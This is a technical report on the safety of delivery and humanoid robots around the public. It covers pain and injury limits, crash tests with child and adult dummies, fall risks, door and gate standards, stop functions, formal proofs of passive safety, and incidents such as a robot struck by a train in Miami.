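| 0.18 m/s | None |
| 0.5 m/s | 3 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 12 cm |
| 1.5 m/s | 28 cm |

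The energy in the collision rises with the square of the speed, so each increase in speed requires much more padding than the one before. A few centimetres of padding on the front of a pavement robot is practical and would keep contact at 0.5 m/s within ISO's limits, if the person can recoil and isn't walking towards the robot. At 1.5 m/s, the robot would need a cushion about half as deep as the robot is wide. Padding is still worth having on a faster robot, because it covers sharp edges and softens a collision when the robot has braked too late. Rain, dirt and frost may change how the padding behaves, and the tests on robot arms don't include these conditions.

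### Pain limits for people who never agreed to contact

The Mainz researchers stated that their limits were for workers. They left out the feet because workers wear safety shoes, and the eyes, larynx and female breast because of the medical risk or because these are especially sensitive. Some people declined to take part because they were afraid of pain, so the sample probably contains few anxious people. Muttray and colleagues did not consider this a problem, since people who work with robots are presumably less afraid of a light squeeze. In public spaces, however, some people wear sandals and some are afraid of robots. DGUV's summary, *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, adds that the results can't readily be applied to people who are ill.

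Newer studies have improved the data without widening the sample much. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey. ISO expected the values to change, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 kept them. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 points on the body. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 healthy men at 29 points and also measured the most pain they could bear.

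*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes a trial in which 37 people experienced real impacts. The results differed considerably from those of earlier studies because each study had used different contact conditions. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) are separating pain in the skin from pain in deeper tissue so that they can build a dummy to replace people in collision tests. The dummy would make robots easier to test, but its pain thresholds would still depend on who took part in the experiments.

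A good argument for using pain as the limit even in public is that healthy people usually feel pain before they are injured, so a robot that causes no pain is unlikely to cause harm. Kirschner and colleagues object that pain is a poor guide to how severe an injury could be, which a risk assessment has to estimate. The alternative is to base limits on the energy that damages the body. Zanella and colleagues note that such limits vary less from person to person, but that the data come mostly from corpses, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions, which provide little information about bruises and other mild injuries. Pain is therefore probably the better measure for light contact.

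Whether bystanders should have to put up with such contact is a separate question. Pedestrians have not agreed to it and may not see the robot coming, whereas the participants in Mainz had agreed to the tests, knew when the pressure was coming and could stop it with a button. The fact that people bump into one another in crowds without asking permission seems a fair defence of a robot that gently nudges someone in a rare accident. It is a much weaker defence of a robot that routinely pushes its way through a crowd, because the people it touches would be putting up with contact to save its operator time. Even in factories, according to Muttray and colleagues, the rules treat clamping as an unwanted event and require the designer to make contact as unlikely as possible.

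A stricter limit for the public would slow robots down further. At both the chewing muscle and the fingertip, the force that hurts the most sensitive tenth of participants is about 40% below the force that hurts the median participant. The permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force, so cutting ISO's limit for the lower leg by 40% would reduce the delivery robot's contact speed from 0.18 to 0.11 m/s.

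## Injuries to children and older people

If a robot fails to detect someone and drives into them at 1.5 m/s, the collision far exceeds ISO's pain-based contact limits, and the severity of the injury then matters.

An injury limit, unlike a pain limit, is tied to the probability of a given kind of damage. Design World's *Collisions with Robots* (2014) describes a German study by the Fraunhofer research organisation that used volunteers to find the point at which contact causes injuries such as bruises, not just pain. Breaking volunteers' bones would be unethical, so the evidence on serious injuries comes from crash-test dummies and methods developed for cars.

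### How researchers measure injury

The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) ranks injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (almost always fatal). Level 2 is moderate and includes many shin bone fractures, while level 3 is serious. Researchers write AIS3+ for an injury of level 3 or worse.

A dummy can't break a bone, so its sensors record accelerations, forces and how far the chest is pushed in. Researchers then convert these readings into probabilities of injury. For the head they mostly use the head injury criterion (HIC):

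HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

Here a is the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), between times t₁ and t₂. The times are in seconds and no more than 15 milliseconds apart. An acceleration of 100 g for 10 milliseconds gives 0.01 × 100^2.5, or 1,000. Stopping the same head in half the time takes 200 g for 5 milliseconds and gives about 2,800. Hard surfaces therefore give much higher values, because they stop the head faster.

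*Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) reports that European car testers associate a 5% chance of serious head injury with a HIC of 500 for a child and 700 for an adult.

*Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (Kim, 2017) cites an experimental study that found the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) poorly suited to collisions with robots and contact force a better indicator of likely fractures. The HIC also doesn't account for rotation of the head, which can injure the brain.

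### Crash tests with a child and an adult

Paez-Granados and Billard carried out the most relevant crash tests at a car-testing centre in Switzerland. They used Qolo, a motorised device that carries people who have lost the use of their legs. It weighs 60 kg alone, about as much as a loaded delivery robot, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. A rail system drove Qolo at a constant speed into a standing dummy, which it struck with a flat nylon plate.

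The child dummy weighed 15 kg and was 1.05 metres tall, like a child of three to five. The adult dummy represented an average man, 1.8 metres tall and weighing 81.5 kg. The child dummy took 14 blows to the head, chest or lower legs, and the adult dummy took five, all to the lower legs. The 60 kg version was tested only on the child dummy's chest.

The three main closing speeds, meaning the speed of the robot and the person relative to each other, were 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. If a robot is driving at 1.5 m/s, the closing speed is 1.5 m/s when it hits a standing child and 3.1 m/s when it hits an adult walking towards it at 1.6 m/s.

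| Closing speed | Child: serious head injury (133 kg) | Child: serious chest injury (60 kg) | Child: serious chest injury (133 kg) | Adult: shin fracture (133 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 3.1 m/s | 14% | 32% | 51% | 22% to 33% |

At 3.1 m/s the child also had about a 20% chance of a serious neck injury. At 1.5 m/s the blow itself caused practically no serious injury, even though it struck the child's head with about 1,500 newtons, nearly 12 times ISO's limit for the skull. A robot can evidently exceed ISO's pain-based limits many times over without causing a serious injury.

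An adult had a 15% risk at a speed that spared a small child, but the two results cover different injuries. The adult figure is for a shin fracture, which counts as moderate, while the child figures include only serious injuries. The child dummy also has no sensors in its lower legs. The robot's force sensor recorded about 860 newtons when it hit them at 1.5 m/s, but there is no accepted way to convert this into a child's risk of fracture. A low robot could therefore break a child's leg at that speed without this appearing in the results.

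Even without serious injury, the child could be hurt. At 1.5 m/s, the head's acceleration peaked at about 62 g, which Paez-Granados and Billard give as the typical threshold for concussion in young people, though that threshold has a wide margin of error.

The adult figure is also uncertain because it depends on which injury measure is used. The 15% comes from a measure that combines compression along the bone with bending, while a second measure, based on compression alone, gave a risk of practically zero at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s. The first measure seems more relevant because a blow from the side mainly bends the shin, but the 15% is best read only as a sign that moderate leg injuries are possible at walking speed.

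### The effect of speed, mass and covering

Paez-Granados and Billard fitted a collision model to the three blows to the child's head and used it to estimate the effects of other speeds, masses and materials. They assumed that the person is walking towards the robot at about 1.5 m/s, so the closing speed is much higher than the robot's own speed.

| Outcome in the model | Robot's speed | Closing speed |
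|---|---|---|
| Concussion, young child | 0.15 m/s | 1.65 m/s |
| Concussion, adult | 0.67 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| 5% risk of skull fracture, child | 1.4 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
| 5% risk of skull fracture, adult | 1.7 m/s | 3.2 m/s |

The article at one point calls the 1.4 m/s a relative speed, but that can't be right, because the HIC was only 44 in the crash test at a relative speed of 1.5 m/s. The supplement clears this up by giving the closing speeds.

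A child can get a concussion from colliding with a robot moving at 0.15 m/s because most of the impact speed comes from the child's own movement. Paez-Granados and Billard put a small child's normal walking speed at about 1.1 m/s. If that child walked head first into a delivery robot driving at 1.5 m/s, the closing speed would be 2.6 m/s. Interpolating between the tests gives a HIC of around 300, which is below the 5% level for serious injury but well into the range where concussion is likely.

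Above 20 kg, a robot's mass hardly affects the severity of a blow to a child's head. In the model, a 20 kg robot produces about 94% of the peak acceleration that a 200 kg robot does. This is because the contact formula uses the reduced mass of the head and robot, which changes little when the robot is much heavier than the head. A child's head weighs about 2.7 kg, so the reduced mass is 2.4 kg for a 20 kg robot and 2.7 kg for a 200 kg robot. A maker would have to make the robot lighter than about 10 kg to reduce the risk substantially.

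Mass seems to matter more for the chest, which has more of the body behind it. At 3.1 m/s, the heavier version pushed the child's chest in by 27.6 millimetres and the lighter one by 23.5. Mass would also matter if a robot ran over someone or pinned them to a wall, but the model covers neither case.

The robot's covering makes a large difference to head injuries. Compared with nylon, polyethylene reduced injury levels by 29% in the model, while stiff carbon fibre raised them by 15%. A soft rubber cut the peak acceleration by up to 82% and the HIC by up to 93%. Playgrounds use similar materials to reduce head injuries. But Paez-Granados and Billard tested only nylon, and the model treats the covering as thick enough to absorb the blow. A thin rubber sheet over a rigid shell would squash flat and protect much less.

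A robot could also back away as soon as it detects a collision. *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* reports tests of a robot that does this using sensors in its wheel drives.

In these 2015 experiments, the robot took 45 to 105 milliseconds to detect contact. The HIC covers at most 15 milliseconds, so the worst of a blow to the head would be over before the robot reacted. Backing away can still help release someone who is trapped.

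### Why the fall can be worse than the blow

Every dummy that was free to fall fell, even at 1.0 m/s. The table compares the blow to the child dummy's head with the same dummy's landings on concrete after blows to any part of the body.

| Closing speed | HIC from the blow to the head | HIC from the falls | Risk of serious head injury from the falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | 971 to 1,532 | 38% to 62% |
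| 1.5 m/s | 44 | 404 to 1,718 | 7% to 68% |
| 3.0 to 3.2 m/s | 549 | 44 to 6,668 | 0.3% to 99% |

In seven of the 14 falls, the child's risk of a serious head injury was above 50%. The adult's risk was also above 50% in one of three falls, after a blow at only 1.5 m/s. At the lowest speed, the child's head injury criterion (HIC) values were roughly 100 times as high for the landings as for the blow to the head.

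Most of the energy in a fall comes from gravity. A head that drops freely from 0.9 metres hits the ground at about 4.2 m/s, and from 1.7 metres at about 5.8 m/s. The robot only has to tip the person over, and concrete is much harder than any reasonable bumper. How the person lands matters more than how fast the robot was going. The three worst landings followed fast blows to the chest, which threw the child dummy forward. Paez-Granados and Billard found that faster blows to the legs could make a dummy fold against the robot first, which softened its landing. The head was largely spared when a shoulder hit the ground first.

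ISO's contact limits don't cover any of this. They cap the force on the part of the body that the robot touches, but whether someone loses their balance depends on the whole push, meaning the force multiplied by how long it lasts. A simple model treats a standing person as an upside-down pendulum. If they don't take a step, they topple once the push moves their centre of gravity faster than

v = d × √(g / h)

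where h is the height of the centre of gravity and d is its horizontal distance from the edge of the feet. For a small child pushed backwards, h might be 0.6 metres and d 5 centimetres, so v is about 0.2 m/s. In the earlier example, the contact limits allowed a 60 kg robot to hit an adult's chest at 0.36 m/s. If it hit a 15 kg child at that speed and the two moved on together, the child would be moving at 0.29 m/s. A push that is gentle enough for the pain limits could therefore knock over a child who doesn't step back in time.

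The tests are better evidence of how severe a fall can be than of how likely it is. All the dummies fell, but they couldn't step back as people do. Paez-Granados and Billard accept this limitation, and expect a healthy young adult to recover more often than an older person with limited mobility. Someone who saw the robot coming would also be more likely to recover.

A robot might contribute to a fall without touching anyone. In *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, Wu, Wang and Hu had a mobile robot approach 16 healthy adults who were picking items from a shelf and guide them away from hazards. The average acceleration of their right thighs rose from 0.48 m/s² without the robot to 0.57 with a slow robot and 0.63 with a faster one. The experiment measured movement and muscle activity, not falls, and the participants were about 25 years old on average. It is still unknown whether such adjustments are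 enough to unbalance a frail person.

### Few trials and borrowed data

Paez-Granados and Billard ran most of their tests only once, and the few near-repeats gave noticeably different results. With the 133 kg robot, the child's risk of serious chest injury was 51% at 3.1 m/s but 40% at 3.2 m/s. Three blows to the adult's leg at 3.1 m/s gave fracture risks of 33%, 33% and 22%. Differences of ten percentage points between conditions may therefore be random variation, as may part of the apparent effect of robot mass on chest injury.

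Converting readings into injury risks adds more uncertainty. Data on injured children are scarce, so the probabilities come from adult data scaled to a child's body. One fall with a HIC of 513 counted as a 12% risk of serious injury, although car testers use a HIC of 500 as their threshold for a 5% risk. For the chest, broken ribs are the only serious injuries with usable data in young children, so the estimates could miss damage to the heart or lungs.

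One child dummy can't represent all children, either. The part of a robot that would hit a five-year-old's chest may hit a toddler's head. The team could not obtain a suitably equipped female dummy and had none that represented an older person. Instead, they used a formula that adjusts the risk of a shin fracture for age and sex. At 3.1 m/s, and counting only compression, the risk for people under 40 was 1.9% for men and 3.2% for women. For people over 70, it was 3.1% for men and 5.5% for women. A table in the supplement gives 1.9% for men and 6.6% for women in the older group, so the exact ratios are doubtful.

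Older people are plausibly at greater risk of injury. *Improving Pedestrian Safety*, from the German car industry association VDA, describes an analysis of accidents in which the car's speed best predicted how badly a pedestrian was hurt, and the pedestrian's age was also essential to the prediction. If age multiplied the 15% risk of a shin fracture at 1.5 m/s by 1.7, an older person's risk would be about 25%, but no robot test has checked this.

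In *Estimating child collision injury based on automotive accident data*, Fujikawa, Kubota and colleagues (2013) had already filled one of these gaps by taking measurements at the head, neck and chest of a dummy representing a six-year-old. According to Kim, the robot weighed 200 kg and drove at 2 and 6 km/h (about 0.6 and 1.7 m/s) into the dummy, which was fixed to a wall. Kirschner and colleagues call this kind of collision the worst case. Fujikawa and colleagues concluded that manufacturers should consider head injuries before bringing mobile robots into places with children.

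Both sets of tests showed that the head is a major concern, but their figures can't be compared directly because the robots, dummies and set-ups were different. No later study appears to have repeated the Swiss tests with more trials or a wider range of dummies. The Swiss tests remain the best guide available, but a city or company that bases a speed limit on them should leave a generous safety margin.

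### Doors, gates and lifts

Children and frail people already use automatic doors, powered gates and lifts without training. The standards for these machines cap their force or energy, and many also require sensors.

The US standard for low-energy swing doors limits the force needed to hold back a stopped door to 67 newtons, according to BHMA's *Power Assist and Low Energy Power Operated Doors* (2026), a summary by the American builders' hardware association. A manual by the door maker Besam gives the limit on the door's kinetic energy as 1.69 joules, which a heavy door can meet only by moving slowly. Faster automatic doors fall under another standard, which limits the force to 133 newtons in the last ten degrees of opening, according to BHMA's *Power Operated Pedestrian Doors*.

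Lift doors may carry more energy. *Elevator Light Curtains*, a page by the sensor maker Avire, gives the European limit as 10 joules at the average closing speed for a door with a device that reopens it.

The European standard for powered gates allows much larger forces. DHF's *Code of practice for automated gates traffic barriers industrial garage doors* (2021), by a British trade body, lists them:

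- 400 newtons where the gate could crush someone
- 1,400 newtons where it could only strike them
- no more than 0.75 seconds above 150 newtons, and no more than 5 seconds above 25 newtons.

An energy limit is easy to apply to a robot. The 60 kg delivery robot has 67.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 m/s. It would have to slow to 0.58 m/s to meet the limit for lift doors and to 0.24 m/s to meet the limit for low-energy swing doors. The swing-door speed is close to the 0.18 m/s that ISO's pain-based limit allows for contact with an adult's shin, although the two rules have different origins.

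The gate limits would be a poor model for robots. In the Swiss tests, the 60 kg robot struck the child's chest at 3.1 m/s with a peak force of about 1,260 newtons. That is below the gate limit of 1,400 newtons, but the estimated risk of serious chest injury was 32%. The comparison is rough because gate inspectors measure force with a different device, but it shows that a standard written for the public can still allow blows that are dangerous to a small child.

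Powered gates have also killed children. *Risks to pedestrians from crushing zones on electrically powered gates* (2010), an alert from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes two deaths in which sliding gates trapped young children against the gate post. The gates had not detected the children, and their closing force exceeded the standard's limits. HSE concluded that a force limit alone was unlikely to be reliable enough. In *Revision of Standards for Powered Doors, Gates and Barriers* (2018), HSE still considered the revised standard insufficient by itself and told installers to keep forces as low as possible and plan for children playing on or near the gate.

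Gate rules also depend on who is present, and this is a more useful precedent than the gates' force limits. DHF says that an automatic gate with limited force always needs an additional sensor to detect people, and that a gate started by hand needs one if its users are untrained. LEIA's *Lift door passenger protection devices* (2018), from the British lift industry, says that since 2003 the accessibility standard for lifts has also called for a contact-free detector covering the full height of the door, in addition to the older limits on force and impact. Even so, Elevator World's *Elevator Door Force* estimates that doors account for more than 40% of lift injuries.

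These machines differ from a robot mainly in that they stay in one place. A door's edge always follows the same path, so the installer knows where it could trap someone and can measure the force there. People can learn where the door is and keep clear of it. In the US standard for low-energy doors, BHMA also requires the user to start the door with a "knowing act", such as pressing a button. A pedestrian does nothing to start a delivery robot, which may approach from behind and hit any part of the body up to its own height. It can also push someone towards a kerb or a wall that its maker never saw. The limits for doors show how little energy regulators accept from a machine that people choose to use, and there is no obvious reason to allow more from a robot that approaches pedestrians.

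## What a stopped robot does and does not guarantee

Speed limits, protective fields and bumpers mostly rely on the robot stopping as the last step. In factories, standstill is usually the safe state, the condition a machine enters when something goes wrong. A stopped truck can't run anyone over, and staff can restart it or tow it away. On a street, a stopped robot may itself be a hazard because of where it is.

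### Stop functions

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a button. A sensor or another safety function triggers a protective stop. The electrical standard for machines, IEC 60204-1, has three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once.
- Category 1 brakes under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brakes under control and leaves the power on.

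An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits a robot that pauses for someone and then carries on, as in the monitored standstill of ISO/TS 15066. The university lecture *Humanoid robots* (Hoffmann, 2024) lists this as the "safety-rated monitored stop". During this stop, the motors hold the robot still, and a safety function cuts the power if the robot moves.

The stop itself must not put anyone in danger. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group at the engineering association IEEE, gives the usual wording as "No new hazards shall be introduced during a stop". This covers the time the robot takes to stop, but not later dangers, such as a train reaching the stopped robot ten minutes afterwards.

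### Passive safety

No robot can avoid every collision with people. A runner can catch a slower robot, and a robot cornered against a wall cannot move away. Guaranteeing that no collisions occur would require restricting what people do. Passive safety is the weaker guarantee that the robot will be at rest in any collision that occurs.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves that a broad class of robot controllers achieves this. The paper's model combines the controller's decisions with the physics of motion. The robot is a point that drives forward along curves, makes a new decision at least every ε seconds, accelerates at up to A and brakes at b. Obstacles, including people, can move in any direction at speeds up to V.

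At each decision, the robot may always brake, and if it is already at rest it may stay there. It may choose a new curve and accelerate only if its distance to every obstacle is greater than

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

where v is its current speed. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The robot needs v/b seconds to brake and travels v²/(2b) in that time, while an obstacle can approach by Vv/b.
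2. During braking, the sum of these two distances shrinks at a rate of v + V. The real gap can't shrink faster than that, so a gap that was large enough when braking began stays large enough until the robot is at rest.
3. The last term covers the time before the next decision. The robot might accelerate throughout that time and then have to lose the extra speed.

The proof shows that if the robot starts at rest, it is never in contact with an obstacle while moving. This holds in every possible run of the model, and tests can cover only some of those runs. The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the proof, with about 85% of the steps automatic.

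### The same distance as in ISO/TS 15066

The condition has nearly the same terms as the protective separation distance. The last column uses the delivery robot from the earlier examples, which drives at 1.5 m/s, responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s². It assumes a person walking at 1.6 m/s.

| Part of the distance | ISO/TS 15066 | Mitsch and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's braking distance | Ss | v²/(2b) | 0.56 m |
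| Robot's travel while it responds | Sr | εv | 0.30 m |
| Person's approach while the robot brakes | Part of Sh | Vv/b | 1.20 m |
| Person's approach while the robot responds | Part of Sh | εV | 0.32 m |

These add up to 2.4 metres, or 2.6 with the earlier allowances for reach and measurement error. If the robot could also accelerate at 1 m/s² while it responds, the proof would require another 0.34 metres.

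Mitsch and colleagues extended the proof to any number of obstacles that can change course at any moment, and to errors in the robot's measured position and speed. They also allowed for weak brakes. If the brakes deliver only half their force, the example distance grows to 4.3 metres, the same as on a dry 10% downhill slope.

A robot must drive much more slowly if the obstacles around it can move. In one worked example, a robot with an obstacle 0.25 metres away, as in a doorway, may drive at up to 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves. The limit falls to 0.12 m/s if obstacles can move at 1 m/s. Designers need to calculate the minimum distances themselves, because the paper's table for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones. The table gives 0.61 metres for the first configuration, but the formula gives 1.7 metres.

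The proof holds for any value of V, but someone has to choose that value, and if it is 1.6 m/s, the proof guarantees nothing about a runner. Mitsch and colleagues propose a monitor that compares the robot's measurements with the model's assumptions while the robot is driving and stops the robot if they disagree. It could detect that a runner is faster than V, but by then the runner may already be too close for the robot to stop in time, as in the earlier example.

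### Room for others to stop

A passively safe robot may pull out in front of a cyclist and stop just before the collision. Passive friendly safety rules this out by requiring the robot to leave others enough room to stop too. The required distance grows by

τV + V²/(2b_o)

where τ is the other party's reaction time and b_o is how hard they can brake. If a walker reacts in half a second and slows at 2 m/s², this adds 1.4 metres, for a total of 4.0. A cyclist at 5 m/s who reacts in one second and brakes at 3 m/s² needs another 9.2 metres, for a total of about 15. That is far beyond the 4-metre protective field of the outdoor scanner described earlier.

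The proof shows that the other party is able to stop, but not that they will. If they don't, Mitsch and colleagues count the robot as safe and blame the other party. In another version of the proof, for robots with a limited field of view, anyone who comes from outside that field and hits the robot is to blame. This is a strange way to assign responsibility when a toddler walks into the side of a delivery robot, though it may be fair between vehicles in marked lanes.

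Both definitions also cover only collisions. A robot that leaves a wheelchair user plenty of room to stop meets the friendly standard, even if she has to stop in the middle of the road.

### A robot on a railway crossing

On 15 January 2026, a delivery robot run by Coco Robotics for Uber Eats stopped on a railway crossing in Miami, and a Brightline passenger train destroyed it. The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) attributes the stop to a hardware failure and reports no injuries. The robot was at rest when the train hit it, so the collision was consistent with passive safety.

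Friendly safety would not have been practical at the rail crossing. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs nearly 390 metres to stop, not counting the driver's reaction time. No pavement robot's safety scanner can check that far along a track, so the robot would have to rely on the crossing signals and be sure it could get all the way across.

Patronis (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to the country's transport accident investigators to ask about the collision, noting that the robot was small compared with the train and that another collision could be far more severe. A heavier robot would endanger a tram more, and standing passengers can also fall if the driver brakes hard.

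Factory trucks have brakes that engage when the power fails, which keeps them from rolling down ramps. Such brakes would make this situation worse by holding the robot in place on the crossing. Pushing a 60 kg robot with locked wheels over dry ground takes roughly 350 newtons, but a bystander could easily roll it away if the brakes were released.

### A robot on a kerb ramp

In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue when she found a Starship robot motionless on the kerb ramp opposite. According to her account, published by NCDJ, a US centre for disability journalism, the robot did not move as the walk signal ended, and the traffic light turned green while she was still in the street. Ackerman then climbed the kerb beside the ramp (Girma, 2020). The university paused its robot tests the same day,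 according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019).

The Pitt News also reports Ackerman's explanation that the robots waited on the ramps before crossing. If so, they were working as designed, and the designer had chosen a bad place for them to wait. Speed and separation monitoring could even keep a robot on the ramp, because the permitted speed falls as the wheelchair approaches. In the earlier example, the robot may not drive forward at all once someone is within about half a metre. It would have to back away, if the space behind it was free.

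Stopping can also confuse people who can't see the robot. Girma, a deafblind lawyer, describes a robot that stopped about a foot from her guide dog's nose. She hoped it would recognise a pedestrian and roll away, but it did not move. Policy Options adds that guide dogs may struggle to get round these robots, and that blind people risk tripping over them or damaging their canes.

### Robots in the way of emergency crews

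The clearest documented case of halted robots delaying emergency crews involves robotaxis. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled in the streets of San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025 and needed human assistance, which slowed the emergency services, according to NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's resource centre for cycling and walking.

A delivery robot is much easier to move than a car. The ones in Jersey City weigh up to 25 kg, so two firefighters could lift one aside. But a power cut, a network failure or a faulty update affects a whole fleet, so many robots could stop at the same time. The failure rate used to define a performance level doesn't include such events.

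A robot that stops indoors can also obstruct an evacuation. If people run out of a station during a fire, they enter the robot's protective field and it stops, possibly in the exit route. The stop prevents the robot from driving into anyone, but people who can't see the floor through the crowd may fall over it.

### A two-legged robot without power

A wheeled robot stays upright when it loses power. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that led to the stop.

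Locking a humanoid robot's joints doesn't guarantee that it will stay upright. Prather and Keller say that designers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable. The humanoid robots in their database are 163 cm tall and weigh 66 kg on average. If a robot of that size toppled like a rigid pole, it would release about 530 joules, nearly eight times the kinetic energy of the 60 kg delivery robot at 1.5 m/s, and its head would hit the ground at about 7 m/s. A robot with limp joints would crumple instead, but it could still trap a small child underneath.

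Having four legs only partly helps a robot stop safely. In the manual for its four-legged RBQ, Rainbow Robotics explains that the emergency stop cuts power to all motors, that the legs don't lock by themselves, and that the robot may still move on slopes, stairs or slippery floors. The company also warns that repeated unnecessary emergency stops can add risk.

Prather and Keller suggest that when someone comes close, the robot could instead put both feet on the ground, stop stepping and adopt a pose from which it would fall away from the person if the power failed. The clear zone around it might have a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its speed. They offer this as an illustration, not a proposed requirement.

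In a crowd, the robot may have no safe direction to fall. A circle of radius 1.63 metres covers 8.3 square metres. In the random crowd used earlier, with 0.5 people per square metre, a circle of that size is empty only about 1.5% of the time. The robot also needs time to put both feet down. If this takes one second, a person can walk another 1.6 metres, so the robot has to react to anyone within 3.2 metres. Even with one person per 20 square metres, a circle of that radius is empty only about a fifth of the time.

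Prather and Keller point out that a robot can fall without any part failing, for instance because someone pushes it too hard. The chance of a fall depends on the ground and what the robot is doing, so it can't be expressed simply as failures per hour. They found no standard test for whether a balance function works well enough to protect people.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. By June 2026, it had reached the committee draft stage, with consultation under way. Novanta, a component maker taking part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would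 put publication in about mid-2028. The European adoption project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

Robot makers have a large role in writing the standard. Tech Briefs reports that the leaders of the US delegation come from Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and an automation trade association. The two companies know more than most about how such robots fall, but they also have a commercial interest in what the standard allows.

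ISO limits the draft to industrial environments, which again excludes places open to the public, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for robots elsewhere. Prather and Keller note that the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 calls for designers to minimise instability but relies on stability tests for wheelchairs, which don't cover robots that balance themselves or take steps. According to ISO, a new edition was in its approval phase in June 2026.

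ISO 18646-5, which reached its final ballot stage in May 2026, describes tests of how well legged service robots walk. ISO states that the document is not intended for verifying or validating safety requirements, so a good result wouldn't show that a robot can walk safely through a shopping centre.

### Sitting, kneeling and falling gently

A two-legged robot could sit or kneel before it cuts its power, much like a category 1 stop. This lowers its centre of gravity and gives it a more stable base. If kneeling halves the height of the centre of gravity, it also halves the energy of any later fall.

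Kneeling works well for planned stops and low batteries, when the robot has a few seconds to spare. It helps less in an emergency, because it requires power, sensors and a working balance controller, and one of these may have failed. A backup battery would cover only the loss of power. Prather and Keller also warn that the movements a robot makes to regain its balance, such as a sudden step or a swing of the arm, can create new hazards for people nearby.

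If the robot can't avoid falling, its design may make the fall less dangerous. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a commercial system whose motors damp the fall instead of going limp. Prather and Keller also mention soft contact points and airbags. Such measures probably reduce injuries, but a maker would have to measure the impact on a child-sized dummy before claiming that a fall was safe. Even after kneeling or falling gently, the robot is still an obstacle.

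### Moving out of the way

A wheeled robot that can still drive could slowly leave the crossing or ramp. From the middle of a 7-metre-wide road, it would reach the kerb in about 12 seconds at 0.3 m/s. If its sensors have failed, it may hit someone on the way, so it would have to keep to the contact limits. At 0.18 m/s, the limit given earlier for a 60 kg robot that hits an adult's shin, it would need 19 seconds. That is much better than staying in the road, provided nobody is trapped against or under the robot.

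The designer would have to decide in advance when moving is safer than standing still, which it often isn't after a collision. In October 2025, a delivery robot hit a cyclist in a Jersey City bike lane, leaving him with a concussion and a broken collarbone. NJDOT BPRC reports that the robot appeared to be leaving the scene until a bystander stopped it.

It is better to avoid stopping in the wrong place. A robot can wait beside a kerb ramp instead of on it, and enter a crossing only when there is free space on the far side. Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot can get across an intersection before a deadline, but they assumed that its engine works and that the crossing traffic never stops or turns back. People stop on kerb ramps, so the free space may disappear while the robot is crossing. A robot whose motor fails halfway will also be stuck in the crossing, whatever rule it followed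 when entering.

### Remote help

Companies also rely on staff who monitor the robots remotely and can take over. This helps when a robot is undamaged but can't decide what to do, such as when it meets a wheelchair user on a ramp. An operator can back it away within seconds if one is free and the connection works.

After a widespread failure, helpers may not be free. Suppose 1,500 vehicles stop at once and each needs five minutes of a helper's time. That is 125 hours of work, so a team of 50 would take two and a half hours to get through them all. A power cut may also disrupt the mobile network that the helpers depend on.

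The Miami robot also had human monitors, according to OECD, but remote control can't free a robot whose hardware has failed. A witness quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Brightline train crushes delivery robot stuck on tracks in Miami* (2026) said the robot had been on the tracks for about 15 minutes. In FOX Business' *Video captures train smashing into food delivery robot*, the same witness says that a nearby delivery driver told Coco where the robot was, and that the train came within minutes. Sending someone to fetch the robot would probably have taken too long, but a call to the railway might have been quick enough. US level crossings display an emergency number for this purpose.

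## How untrained bystanders behave around robots

Factory rules rely on people as well as on brakes and scanners, and employers do a good deal to prepare those people. A warehouse worker who finds a stalled truck, for example, knows where its stop button is and whom to call. The people in Miami who saw a robot on the railway tracks had to work this out for themselves.

### What an employer provides

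In most countries, the law requires employers to assess the risks to their staff, instruct them and supervise their work. The table lists the main conditions these duties create in a factory, a protection that depends on each condition, and the nearest substitute in public spaces.

| In a factory | Protection that depends on it | Nearest substitute in public |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Slow driving with person detection muted, which assumes that people step aside | Outreach events, signs and experience |
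| Supervision | Separation distances, which assume that nobody runs | Remote staff, who can stop the robot but not the runner |
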